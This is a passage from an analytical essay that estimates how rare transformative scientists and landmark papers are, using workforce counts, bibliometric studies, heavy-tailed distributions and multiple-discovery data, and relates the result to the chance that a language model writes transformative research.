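The formula also reproduces Price's result. Under Gastfriend's assumption that researchers earn a doctorate at 27 and die at 80, L is 53 years and the bracket is 0.87, so 87 percent of all researchers who have ever lived are alive now. Starting the count in 1900, as Gastfriend did, raises this only to 88 percent.

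| Current workforce | 30-year careers | 20-year careers | 10-year careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 million (2015) | 12 million | 16 million | 27 million |
| 12 million (2023) | 18 million | 22 million | 38 million |
| 18 million (2023, adjusted for part-time work) | 26 million | 34 million | 56 million |

A similar calculation explains much of the gap between the World Bank's figure and the number of Scopus identifiers. UNESCO's total for 2013 was 7.8 million, which implies about 7.2 million in 2011. If careers last 10 years, about twice that many people, or 14 million, would have worked in research at some point in the preceding 16 years. If careers last 30 years, fewer than 9 million would have. The first estimate is close to the 15 million identifiers that Ioannidis and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, because many paid researchers never publish and many authors are not paid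 researchers, but it shows that a total of 15 million is possible without millions of duplicates.

Real careers vary in length, and this raises the total. Suppose that half of all researchers leave after one year and the other half stay for 19. The average is still 10 years, but a workforce of 12 million now implies 43 million people instead of 38 million. Those who leave after a year make up little of the present workforce, but each of them adds to the total. This matters because so many authors publish only once. However, some researchers continue working after their last paper. An engineer might publish her doctoral work, then do research at a company for 30 years without publishing again.

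Faster growth lowers the total, because it makes past researchers fewer compared with present ones. Dong and colleagues found that the number of authors doubled every 11 years between 1900 and 2015. At that rate, 12 million researchers with 10-year careers would imply a total of 26 million, instead of the 38 million implied by doubling every 18 years. Part of the growth in author numbers reflects longer author lists and wider database coverage, so 18 years is a better guide to growth in the number of people. Both world wars also interrupted growth.

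### What the employment figures leave out

Among the people UNESCO already covers, part-time work makes the largest difference to the count. Ayan and colleagues extrapolated that 35 million people worldwide did the work of 23 million full-time equivalents, or about three people for every two full-time jobs. Applying that ratio to UNESCO's 12 million gives 18 million people, as in the last row of the table. The ratio is rough, since it covers technicians and support staff as well as researchers and varies between countries. But the correction should clearly be upward, because a university lecturer who made a great discovery would appear on the lists as a whole person.

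Whether to count technicians and support staff depends on how "researcher" is defined. UNESCO counted an average of about 14.3 million full-time equivalents of R&D personnel between 2014 and 2018, around 60 percent more than the number of researchers alone. Leaving them out is reasonable because few of them choose what to investigate, though the distinction is imperfect, since Faraday started as a laboratory assistant.

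Industrial researchers are harder to count with author databases than with employment surveys. Business employs two-thirds of the American graduates whose main activity is R&D. Yet in a random sample of Scopus authors outside the persistent group, Ioannidis and colleagues could place only 6.5 percent in industry and could not classify the employers of another 20 percent. Both kinds of record may also miss secret research, since a government can keep its weapons scientists out of journals and its own surveys. But even if secret laboratories had employed one person for every ten in open research, which would be a great many, the total would rise by only a tenth.

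Students account for some of the difference between the low and high totals. UNESCO counts master's and doctoral students who do R&D, and many of them leave research as soon as they graduate. They belong in the denominator if it covers everyone who has tried research. A count of only those who made a career of it would exclude them and be closer to the total in the 30-year column.

Scholars before 1900 barely affect the total. If 30 million people have done research and their number has always doubled every 18 years, only about 260,000 of them had started by 1900. That growth rate is certainly wrong for the distant past, since it implies almost no researchers in ancient Greece or medieval Baghdad. But even if the true number before 1900 were a million, the total would rise by less than 3 percent.

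### Thirty million, give or take a factor of three

The low end of the range, 10 million, fits a strict definition. It is close to the 12 million that the formula gives for the 2015 workforce with 30-year careers, and to the number of Scopus authors with three or more papers, after some allowance for split records.

The high end, 100 million, includes nearly anyone who has contributed to a scholarly document or held a job that was mainly R&D. OpenAlex has about that many profiles. Assuming 10-year careers, the 35 million people now doing R&D as their main activity would imply 110 million over all time. Counting all 97 million people with R&D as a first or second activity would be too broad for this purpose, because it would compare Darwin with people who spend an afternoon a week improving a product. It would also put the all-time total above 140 million, even with 30-year careers.

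Thirty million lies between these extremes, and two separate methods give totals close to it. UNESCO's latest figure, adjusted for part-time work, implies 26 million researchers if careers last 30 years and 34 million if they last 20. Scopus lists 36 million authors with at least one article or conference paper, a number that includes duplicates but leaves out most people who never published. Neither method is precise, but both would need large errors to change the total by more than a factor of three.

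Murray's inventory stops in 1950, so its denominator should be much smaller than the full 30 million researchers, most of whom are alive today. Projecting the growth backward from 2023 gives about 1.8 million people who had started research by 1950 if the total doubled every 18 years, 1 million if every 15, and 300,000 if every 11. A reasonable figure is therefore about 1 million, uncertain by roughly a factor of three in either direction.

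## Turning the two counts into a quantile

One hundred transformative scientists among 30 million researchers is one in 300,000, or 18.2 bits. The table repeats this division for the other working numbers. The longest list is the 982 people in the dataset of major discoveries.

| People credited | Among 10 million researchers | Among 30 million | Among 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1 million (19.9 bits) | 1 in 3 million (21.5 bits) | 1 in 10 million (23.3 bits) |
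| 100 | 1 in 100,000 (16.6 bits) | 1 in 300,000 (18.2 bits) | 1 in 1 million (19.9 bits) |
| 982 | 1 in 10,000 (13.3 bits) | 1 in 31,000 (14.9 bits) | 1 in 100,000 (16.6 bits) |

The results range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. That thousandfold uncertainty is only ten bits, but if producing and judging one sample costs a dollar, each success costs between about $10,000 and $10 million on average.

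The choice of list accounts for 6.6 of the ten bits in the range, so better records would not narrow the range much. The other 3.3 bits come from the number of researchers, which is the only uncertain quantity within a row.

The extremes are also less plausible than the middle. To get 1 in 10 million, we have to be very strict about who transformed a science and very loose about who did research. But anyone who counts product engineers as researchers should probably count Edison and Watt as transformative, which raises both counts. The 1 in 10,000 figure has the opposite problem, because we have to count hundreds of minor discoverers as transformative but leave out most of the people who tried research and quit.

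### Rates before and after 1900

Murray's inventories include roughly 1,170 people in science, medicine and technology, and about a million people had done research by 1950, when he stopped counting. That is one in 850, or 9.7 bits. The dataset of major discoveries, which is about as long but runs to 2022, gives 14.9 bits. The results differ by five bits mainly because tens of millions of people entered research after 1950.

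Pooling all of history therefore mixes very different rates. To separate them, we need the number of researchers before 1900, but records are sparse. One rough set of estimates puts the number of working scientists at about 300 in 1766, 1,000 in 1800 and 10,000 in 1844. If the number then doubled every 18 years, it reached about 86,000 in 1900. If careers lasted 30 years, about 130,000 people had done research by then. Biographical reference works cover only about 12,000 of them, while projecting today's workforce backward gives 260,000. A reasonable round figure is 100,000, so nearly all of the 30 million researchers started after 1900.

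The lists also need to be split at 1900. In *Redefining the scientific method*, Krauss (2024) places 633 of the 761 major discoveries in the dataset in the Nobel era. The earlier discoveries have about one credited person each, so roughly 130 of the 982 people made theirs before 1900 and roughly 850 made theirs later. For the shorter list of 100 people, the table uses an assumed even split.

| List | Before 1900 (100,000 researchers) | Since 1900 (30 million) | Pooled |
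|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 1 in 2,000 (11.0 bits) | 1 in 600,000 (19.2 bits) | 1 in 300,000 (18.2 bits) |
| 982 people | 1 in 770 (9.6 bits) | 1 in 35,000 (15.1 bits) | 1 in 31,000 (14.9 bits) |

The pooled rates are close to the modern ones because more than 99 percent of researchers started after 1900, but a researcher before 1900 was 150 times as likely to make the list of 100 as the pooled rate implies. The pooled rate still overstates modern researchers' success by a factor of two, because it includes people like Newton and Darwin. The even split of the list between the two periods is a guess, but the modern rate does not depend on it much. If 70 of the 100 worked before 1900, the modern rate is 1 in a million, and if only 30 did, it is 1 in 430,000.

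Goetz, in an online comment, reported a similar decline. Using four lists of advances, he found that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He assumed that the number of scientists had grown as fast as the number of journals, which was questioned in the same discussion because papers per scientist and authors per paper have both risen. Still, if the number of scientists doubled every 18 years, it would grow about 2,200-fold in two centuries. Advances per scientist would then fall by roughly as much as Goetz reported if the number of listed advances per decade stayed the same.

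The decline may reflect how people make lists more than how well scientists work. The Nobel committees give about the same number of prizes each year however many people do research, so prizes per researcher halve whenever the number of researchers doubles. Lower standards for becoming a researcher explain less of the decline. Gastfriend notes that if the share of published findings that hold up halved during the twentieth century, that would cancel only one of about seven doublings in the number of papers. In the table, the two eras differ by eight bits on the list of 100, and a halving of quality would account for one of those bits.

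Even the rate since 1900 averages over periods with different rates. With the number of researchers doubling every 18 years, about 84 percent of all researchers started after 1975, but only 16 percent of the major discoveries date from after that year. Some of that gap will close as historians and prize committees recognize more recent discoveries.

For a model that does research today, the modern rate is the better comparison. It is half the pooled rate (one bit rarer), a difference well within the uncertainty, so 1 in 300,000 can remain the central estimate, though it doesn't apply to the seventeenth century.

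### Why standard deviations mislead

If talent followed a bell curve, the quantile could be restated as a number of standard deviations above the average. One person in 300,000 would be at least 4.5 standard deviations above it, which is an IQ score of about 168 on a scale with a standard deviation of 15 points. The whole first table would fall between 3.7 and 5.2 standard deviations.

On this reading, transformative scientists are not far beyond very good ones. The top 1 percent starts at 2.3 standard deviations above the average, which is already halfway to the transformative level. Searching more people also brings quickly diminishing returns. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper bound of √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average for the expected best of n random draws from a bell curve. For 300,000 draws the bound is 5.0, and a closer approximation from the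 same page gives 4.6. For 10 billion draws the expected best is 6.4, so drawing 33,000 times as many people adds less than two standard deviations.

None of this follows from the counts, because one in 300,000 is only a rank, and a rank is compatible with a distribution of any shape. IQ scores follow a bell curve because test designers scale them that way. Nobody has built a similar scale for the ability to transform a science, and the distributions of the parts of scientific work that people can measure look quite different from a bell curve.

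Output is the easiest part to measure. In *Top performers and top journals*, Kwiek and Roszka (2026) cite their earlier finding that the top 1 percent of Polish scientists produced about 10 percent of the country's research, and the top 10 percent produced about half. A bell curve cannot produce shares this unequal. Because output cannot be negative, the standard deviation could not be much more than a third of the average, which would give the top 10 percent about 16 percent of the research and the top 1 percent about 2 percent.

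Curves that fit better have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. One candidate is the lognormal, on which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. It arises when many independent factors multiply instead of adding up. A researcher who is somewhat better than average at finding problems, solving them, writing up the results and getting money would then be far ahead in total. The level that 1 in 300,000 people reach, divided by the level at the edge of the top 1 percent, is

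e^(σ(4.50 − 2.33))

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm.

The other common candidate is a power law, in which the share of people above a level x is proportional to x^(−a). The same ratio is then 3,000^(1/a), because 1 in 300,000 is 3,000 times rarer than 1 in 100. Murray's scores follow the Lotka curve, which is a power law. In Lotka's original 1926 version, the number of authors with n papers falls as 1/n², so the share with at least n papers falls roughly as 1/n, and a is about 1.

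The Polish figures give rough estimates of σ and a. For a lognormal, σ has to be about 1.05 to match the top 1 percent's share of output and about 1.28 to match the top 10 percent's share. For a power law, a has to be 2 and 1.43, respectively. Neither curve matches both shares exactly with a single value, but the lognormal comes closer.

| Shape of the curve | Output at 1 in 300,000, compared with the edge of the top 1 percent | Rise in the number of people above the 1 in 300,000 level if everyone produced 10 percent more |
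|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, with a standard deviation a third of the average | 1.4 times | 20 times |
| Lognormal, fitted to the Polish shares | 10 to 16 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| Power law, fitted to the Polish shares | 55 to 270 times | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| Power law, Lotka's version | 3,000 times | 1.1 times |

The same quantile is compatible with a gap of 40 percent or of several thousandfold. Nobody publishes 3,000 times as many papers as a researcher at the edge of the top 1 percent, so a power law for paper counts must stop holding somewhere before that point.

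The last column matters more for AI. If the quality of a model's research followed a bell curve, a small general improvement would make top-level work far more common. With heavy tails, the same improvement would hardly change how often the model produced such work, so developers would have to make the model many times better.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure science, because a transformative scientist may write few. Citations come closer to measuring importance, and they have heavy tails too. In the Q-model, a paper's impact is a number Q specific to the scientist, multiplied by a random factor p that represents luck. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) tested the model's assumptions on its own data and found that impact, productivity and Q all follow lognormal distributions. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fitted the model separately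 and got results consistent with the original findings about scientists.

Citations probably exaggerate how much better the best papers are, though. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) describes studies of misprints in reference lists, which suggest that authors copy about 80 percent of their citations from other papers. If so, frequently cited papers gain more citations whatever their merits, and copying alone can produce a very skewed distribution. Heavy-tailed citations are therefore weaker evidence for heavy-tailed quality than they seem, but they still give no reason to prefer a bell curve.

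Some tasks also have a threshold, and for these even the right curve gives little information about distance. Most physicists in 1910, for example, were not producing general relativity at all, so comparing their rate with Einstein's would show little about how far they were from producing it.

### From people to papers

A language model writes texts, so the next step is to work out how rare transformative papers are. Two studies counted important papers in different ways and found almost the same frequency.

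Bornmann, Ye and Ye (2018), in *Identifying landmark publications in the long run using field-normalized citation data*, followed about five million papers published from 1980 to 1990 for 25 years. They found that 1,013 of them, just under 0.02 percent, were "outstandingly cited" throughout. These papers were highly cited soon after publication and remained so for decades.

*Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality* (Mariani, Medo and Zhang, 2016) uses a list of 87 papers that editors at the American Physical Society chose for lasting contributions to physics. They make up 0.019 percent of the 449,935 papers that the society's journals published between 1893 and 2009. The editors considered only the short papers called letters, and the latest one they chose dates from 2001, so the frequency among eligible papers must be higher.

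Both results are about 1 in 5,000, or 12.3 bits. The agreement shows that the figure does not depend entirely on citations, but it is partly luck, since the editors could have chosen 50 papers or 200. Mariani and colleagues found that a measure giving more weight to citations from important papers identified the editors' choices better than simple citation counts did. The two methods would therefore select some different papers even if they agreed on the number.

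Landmark papers are much more common than papers that transform a science. A single decade produced about 1,000 landmark papers by Bornmann and colleagues' standard, whereas the working list has 100 transformative scientists for all of history. Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito (2022), in *Common bibliometric approaches fail to assess correctly the number of important scientific advances*, suggest that perhaps 1 in 10,000 papers or fewer report Nobel-level achievements, which is at least 13.3 bits. Even these include papers that did not transform a science, because many Nobel Prizes go to work that improves an existing framework.

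To estimate the frequency of transformative papers directly, we need the total number of papers. Five million papers between 1980 and 1990 imply about 110 million by 2023 if the total doubled every 9 years, and about 60 million if it doubled every 15. If we take 100 million as the total and assume that each of the 100 transformative scientists wrote one transformative paper, such papers are 1 in a million, or 19.9 bits. If each scientist wrote three, they are 1 in 330,000, or 18.3 bits.

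These figures are close to the 18.2 bits for people because two larger effects nearly cancel. If each transformative scientist wrote 100 papers, together they wrote 10,000 of the 100 million, so a random paper has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being by one of them, which is 13.3 bits. They are easier to find among papers than among people because they wrote much more than average. But if only one of each scientist's 100 papers was decisive, finding it takes another 6.6 bits, for a total of 19.9. The number of papers per scientist does not affect the total, because someone who wrote 300 would be three times as easy to find, but each of her papers would be a third as likely to be the decisive one.

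A scientist's ordinary papers matter if we want a model to imitate her. *The Distribution of the Asymptotic Number of Citations to Sets of Publications* (2015) found that citations to a single researcher's papers fit a lognormal curve. The curve's shape did not depend on how many papers the researcher had written, so prolific researchers seem to draw more often from the same kind of distribution. In the Q-model, too, a high Q raises the expected impact of everything a scientist writes but does not remove the luck. A model that perfectly imitated the scientist with 100 papers would therefore write something decisive about once in 100 tries. Treating "one researcher in 300,000" as "one sample in 300,000" wrongly assumes that the imitated scientist always does her best work.

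Most training text is not research. Developers rarely publish the exact mixture, so any share is an assumption. If research papers made up 3 percent of the documents, a random document would be about 33 times less likely to be a decisive paper than a random paper. This adds 5 bits, for a total of about 25. But the dilution matters only when the model writes without instructions. A prompt that looks like the start of a journal article removes almost all of it.

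Famous work, by contrast, appears in the training text many times. A model may reproduce a passage from *On the Origin of Species* far more often than 1 time in a million without doing any new biology. Only new work should count, so the frequency of great papers in the training text is not the frequency at which a model will write new ones.

A paper also isn't always the discovery itself. According to Krauss, 94 percent of the major discoveries required observation and 75 percent required experiments. Only 6 percent required neither, such as the mathematical proof for black holes. A model can write a convincing report of an experiment that nobody ran, but the report would be worthless as science. If a system could only write and had no data from others, about 6 percent of major discoveries would be open to it, which would add 4 bits. With other people's observations, many more discoveries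 would be open to it. Einstein developed special relativity without running an experiment, and the structure of DNA came from X-ray images that already existed.

### Work that takes several rare steps

Some scientific achievements take more than one decisive piece of work. If success requires k steps, and each succeeds independently with probability r, the chance that all succeed is rᵏ, or k·log₂(1/r) bits. If each step succeeds 1 time in 100, the chance of completing three steps is 1 in a million (19.9 bits), and the chance of completing five is 1 in 10 billion (33.2 bits). If each paper had a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a landmark, the chance of writing two landmark papers in a row would be 1 in 25 million.

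This formula makes it easy to count the same difficulty twice. The frequency of decisive papers, 1 in a million, already includes everything the researchers had to get right before publishing, so multiplying again makes sense only for work that goes beyond a single paper. The size of a step is also a choice. A 1-in-a-million paper could be divided into two steps at 1 in 1,000 each or twenty steps at about 1 in 2 each, so r has no meaning until the step is defined.

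The more serious problem is independence. Citation data give a rare chance to see when repeated multiplication works. In the method that Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito use, if a share r of a university's papers is among the world's most cited 10 percent, about r² should be in the top 1 percent and r⁴ in the top 0.01 percent, because each tenfold cut keeps the same share of the remaining papers. For the world as a whole, r is 0.1, so r⁴ is 1 in 10,000. For a university with r = 0.2, it is 1 in 625.

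Small differences in r therefore produce large gaps at the top. Between 2017 and 2020, Stanford University published 3,708 papers in the physical sciences and engineering, and the University of São Paulo published 3,681. At the top 0.01 percent level, Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito put Stanford ahead by a factor of 47. Under their formula, an r only 2.6 times as high is enough to produce that gap.

The method fails for Japan, which wins many more Nobel Prizes than its share of highly cited papers would predict. Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito attribute this to its mix of research. Some groups try to extend basic knowledge, while many others work on small technical improvements that few people will cite. If a country has two groups with 500 papers each, and r is 0.2 for one and 0.02 for the other, the average of 0.11 predicts 0.15 papers in the top 0.01 percent. Calculating the groups separately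 gives 0.8, more than five times as many, nearly all from the group with the higher r.

The same thing happens with chains of steps, because a language model learns from a mixture of authors. Suppose one in 1,000 of its drafts imitates a superb researcher, who gets each step right half the time, while the rest imitate people who get a step right once in 1,000 tries. The superb drafts get three steps in a row right an eighth of the time, so about 1 in 8,000 of all drafts does so, or 13 bits. Across all drafts, a single step succeeds about 1 time in 670, so treating the three steps as independent would give about 1 in 300 million, or 28 bits. The steps are not independent because success at the first is evidence that the draft is a superb one, which raises the chance of success at the second from 1 in 670 to about 1 in 6.

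Human careers show this kind of dependence. A scientist's Q affects all of her papers, so someone who has written one excellent paper is more likely than average to write another. The hot-streak model adds periods in which a scientist's work is better than usual, which would bunch her successes together.

Few scientists complete a whole chain of steps alone, and most build on what other people have already done. A model trained on the published record likewise starts from everything in it and has to supply only the missing steps. Researchers can also check a step and retry it before going on, so one failure doesn't necessarily ruin the chain.

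Dependence between steps can also make long chains harder. An uncaught early mistake spoils even good later steps. A generative model continues a text the way similar texts usually continue. After an unusually good beginning, it might continue as a great scientist would, or it might return to ordinary work, because most promising beginnings in its training data led to ordinary papers. To estimate the chance that the whole chain succeeds, we would need to measure how often the model succeeds at each step after getting the previous ones right.

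## How much of the rarity belongs to the person

One researcher in 300,000 is credited with transforming a science. That takes ability, a chance to do the work, a field where a transformation is possible, and recognition afterward. If ability accounts for nearly all of the 18.2 bits of rarity, a generative model has to imitate a very rare mind. But if most of them come from circumstances, imitating a very good scientist may be enough, as long as someone puts the model in the right situation.

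For example, if 1 researcher in 1,000 had the ability, and 1 in 300 of those also had the luck, ability would account for 10 bits and luck for the other 8.2.

### How rare the ability is

Nobody has a test for the ability to transform a science, so we have to start from traits that psychologists can measure. In *The number of exceptional people*, Gignac (2025) simulated the intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability of 20 million people. He chose these traits because earlier research had found them to be the best predictors of success in work and life. Each trait followed a bell curve. Intelligence was almost unrelated to the other two, while conscientiousness and emotional stability had a correlation of 0.42.

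About 16 percent of the simulated people were at or above average on all three traits, and 0.94 percent were at least one standard deviation above average. Eighty-five per million were at least two standard deviations above, which Gignac calls exceptional. Only one of the 20 million reached three standard deviations.

If the traits had been independent, 12 people per million would have been exceptional instead of 85. The correlations make such people seven times as common, a difference of 2.8 bits.

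Eighty-five per million is 1 in 11,800, or 13.5 bits. At that rate, about 700,000 of today's roughly 8.2 billion people would be exceptional on all three traits, compared with 100 names on the working list. The gap is smaller among researchers but still large. If every researcher is at least one standard deviation above average in intelligence and researchers are otherwise like everyone else, about 1 in 1,900 of them would be exceptional on all three traits. That is 16,000 of the 30 million researchers, or 160 for each name on the list.

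This comparison depends heavily on the cutoff. The simulation would give exactly 1 in 300,000 at some cutoff between two and three standard deviations, but it doesn't show which cutoff transforming a science requires. Gignac describes his figures as upper bounds, because requiring further traits would shrink the group. But he had recruitment in mind, and a great scientist may not need all three traits. Newton had a breakdown in 1693 and might well have fallen below the cutoff for emotional stability. If intelligence alone mattered, 23,000 people per million would pass at two standard deviations.

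Mathematics contests provide more direct evidence, because they measure talent before contestants have a reputation. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, matching them to databases of doctorates, publications and citations, and to lists of prizewinners. Higher scorers were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, published more and were cited more.

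About 1 in 500 of the contestants won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. A gold medalist at the olympiad was 50 times as likely to win one as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics program. That is 5.6 bits of extra selection from a school contest. Luck or credit alone can't easily explain so large a difference, although a gold medal may lead to some opportunities. Agarwal and Gaule don't try to separate innate talent from practice, but the distinction hardly matters for imitating such a person.

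Even so, 499 out of 500 contestants did not win. Some lacked the ability, and others chose different careers. The number of medals is also limited to four every four years.

### Whether someone else would have done it

Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 cases in which more than one person made the same invention or discovery at about the same time. They concluded that inventions do not depend on any one inventor and become inevitable once the preconditions are in place. By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had listed 261 cases. He noticed that scholars had independently arrived at the idea of multiple discovery many times since the early nineteenth century.

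Lists of examples can't show how common independent discovery is, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that estimate the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. Structural biologists deposit finished models of proteins in a confidential database before they publish, which makes duplicates easy to find. More than one team had independently worked on 2.9 percent of those proteins. American patent disputes imply a much lower rate, about 0.02 percent.

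Clancy uses these rates to ask what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If someone else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing the same idea each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent, so most ordinary papers would not be replaced in that time.

Important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. As an illustration, Clancy supposes that an important idea has a 10 percent chance of being published each year. The chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years then falls to 12 percent.

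*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* looks only at important inventions. It takes about 190 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, all dating from 1800 to 1970, and checks whether anyone else had worked on each. In 105 cases, somebody else had made a serious attempt or described a mechanism that could have worked. In 72 cases, somebody else had succeeded or come close. Some of these classifications are uncertain because it is often unclear whether an inventor knew about a rival's work.

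We can estimate from this how many capable people there were for each success. Suppose the number of people who succeed at a possible invention follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, with an average of λ. History records only the inventions with at least one success. Among those, the share with two or more is

1 − λ/(e^λ − 1)

Setting this equal to 72/190 gives λ = 0.89. The average number of successful inventors per recorded invention is then λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) = 1.5. Using 105 cases instead of 72 gives 1.9. Counting the rivals would therefore make the ability 1.5 to 1.9 times as common, a change of 0.6 to 0.9 bits.

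The same model gives little support to the idea that inventions are inevitable. With λ at 0.89, 41 percent of the equally important inventions that were possible in the period would have gone unmade.

These counts leave out people who would have succeeded later but stopped when they heard the news. At 10 percent a year, about three more people would make an important discovery over a 30-year career. Including the original discoverer makes four, which raises the correction to 2 bits.

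When politics has kept scientists apart, some discoveries have stayed on one side for decades. Clancy describes how the topics of papers from the two sides diverged during the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years, then learned after the Cold War that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. However, a later essay on inventions, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, estimates that 107 of 166 inventions appeared within 50 years of first becoming plausible. An AI model supplied the dates, so they are rough.

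Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust and the branches are not. That seems right to me, but it does not make the people who built the trunk ordinary. Leibniz, Newton's rival over calculus, was one of the most able people in Europe. Multiple discovery shows that science often did not depend on a particular person, but it may still have needed someone nearly as rare.

### Why more people have not meant more Einsteins

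The world has almost five times as many people as it did in 1905, when Einstein published special relativity, and more than 100 times as many researchers. If only ability mattered, we might expect at least five living Einsteins. One Einstein is too small a sample for an exact prediction, but the same puzzle appears in the longer lists, where success rates fell steeply after 1900 (from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 600,000 for the list of 100).

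Simonton argued in 2013 that scientific genius may be extinct, at least in the natural sciences. He finds it hard to imagine that scientists have overlooked any phenomenon that deserves a discipline alongside physics, chemistry, biology and astronomy. He writes that for more than a century, new disciplines have been hybrids of these, such as biochemistry, and that much of the best work now comes from large, well-funded teams. Fields are also unlikely to adopt new frameworks, because in Kuhn's account they do so only during a crisis, and most fields have only minor unsolved problems. Simonton allows a possible exception for theoretical physics, which has not reconciled gravity with the other forces.

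Simonton thinks a first-rate researcher may now need more raw intelligence than a genius did in the sixteenth or seventeenth century, because there is so much more to learn first. On this view, which does not involve a decline in ability, thousands of people could have done what Galileo did, but the opportunity has gone.

In Scientific American's *Is the age of scientific genius over?*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar accepts part of this, since the electron can be discovered only once. But he argues that revolutions can also connect one level of nature to another. Neuroscientists know the parts of the brain fairly well but have no theory that links neurons to behavior. Such a theory would be a revolution even though it would add nothing to fundamental physics. Jogalekar also thinks that one person could still make a theoretical breakthrough using data from a huge collaboration.

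In *Where Geniuses Hide Today*, Pueyo argues that people look for geniuses in the wrong fields. He says old fields are saturated, so the equivalents of Newton work in new ones, and he gives Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as an example. He also counts film directors and YouTube stars, so his category of "genius" is very broad. His narrower claim that new fields offer more openings is consistent with Simonton's account of old fields. Pueyo and Simonton disagree mainly about whether new fields will keep appearing.

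In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimate how much harder discovery has become. They define research productivity as the growth rate of economic productivity divided by the effective number of researchers. In the United States, the number of researchers rose by a factor of 23 from the 1930s to the 2000s while growth slowed by less than half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.4 bits. It also fell in narrower fields. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5 percent a year.

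Under this measure, an idea is whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so later ideas have to add more in absolute terms to count the same. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Their result supports the view that equally able people now achieve less, but it concerns economic growth, and a new theory of gravity might add nothing to growth for a century.

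Two recent papers dispute this interpretation. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked patents at all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had increased. Firms that patented more still grew more productive, but the growth that patents don't account for declined. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, found that research had become more effective at raising a firm's productivity. It argues that overall growth is slow because new ideas make rivals' technology obsolete sooner, so each gain lasts less time.

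Both papers weaken the claim that research in general has become less fruitful. They provide less evidence about transformative work, because a patent can cover a very small improvement. If researchers produce more patents per dollar, each patent may just represent a smaller advance.

Studies of disruptiveness are more relevant to this question. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 105 studies, a large majority of which report a decline in disruptiveness. One of them, covering 41 million papers, found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020. Yet the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same for six decades.

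Three of the five people who wrote the review also wrote the 2023 paper that made the decline famous, so they are not neutral judges. Critics have attributed the decline to papers whose references are missing from the databases, and another study found that it was indistinguishable from noise after statistical controls. Wu and colleagues reply that the second study covers only the years from 1995, after the steepest fall, and that studies of patent texts, cars and Japanese woodblock prints show declines without using citations. They also list exceptions that fit Pueyo's argument, such as AI research, which became more disruptive after 2014.

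If opportunities for major advances were scarce and able people were not, we would expect the number of major advances to stay roughly constant even as the number of researchers grew rapidly. We would expect the same if journals, prize committees and readers could pay attention to only so many advances. If opportunities are scarce, a model with Einstein's ability will mostly do good ordinary science, whereas if attention is scarce, its best work may be transformative but go unnoticed.

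### Who gets the chance

Some people who could have transformed a science never tried. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, the economist Alex Bell and colleagues (2019) linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Children with high mathematics scores in third grade were more likely to become inventors, but among children with similar scores, rich children were still much more likely to do so than poor children. Bell and colleagues call the missing inventors "lost Einsteins" and estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families.

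Most patent holders are not Einsteins. The larger problem for our purposes is that lost Einsteins, like the women whom universities kept out, are missing from the counts of both transformative scientists and all researchers, so they barely affect the quantile. The barriers change the quantile only if they excluded able people more or less often than others, or held people back after they entered research.

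Agarwal and Gaule measured something close to the second effect by comparing olympiad contestants who had the same scores but came from different countries. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 percent fewer mathematics papers and received 56 percent fewer citations than those from high-income countries. Some had left mathematics, so the figures include people who never became researchers.

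Only 11 percent of the contestants came from low-income countries, and the penalty was smaller for those from middle-income countries. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that removing the penalty everywhere would raise the contestants' total publications by 10 percent and their citations by 17 percent. If able researchers became 17 percent more likely to succeed, the correction would be 0.2 bits. The true effect of poverty is probably larger, because anyone who reaches the olympiad has already overcome many obstacles, but researchers' chances of success would have to double to move the estimate by one bit.

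### Who gets the credit

Small differences in early recognition can grow into large ones. A young scientist with one admired paper gets a better job, which brings the grants and good students that lead to more papers. Readers choosing among many papers also pick the names they know. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. In 1968, Merton named the part that concerns credit the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

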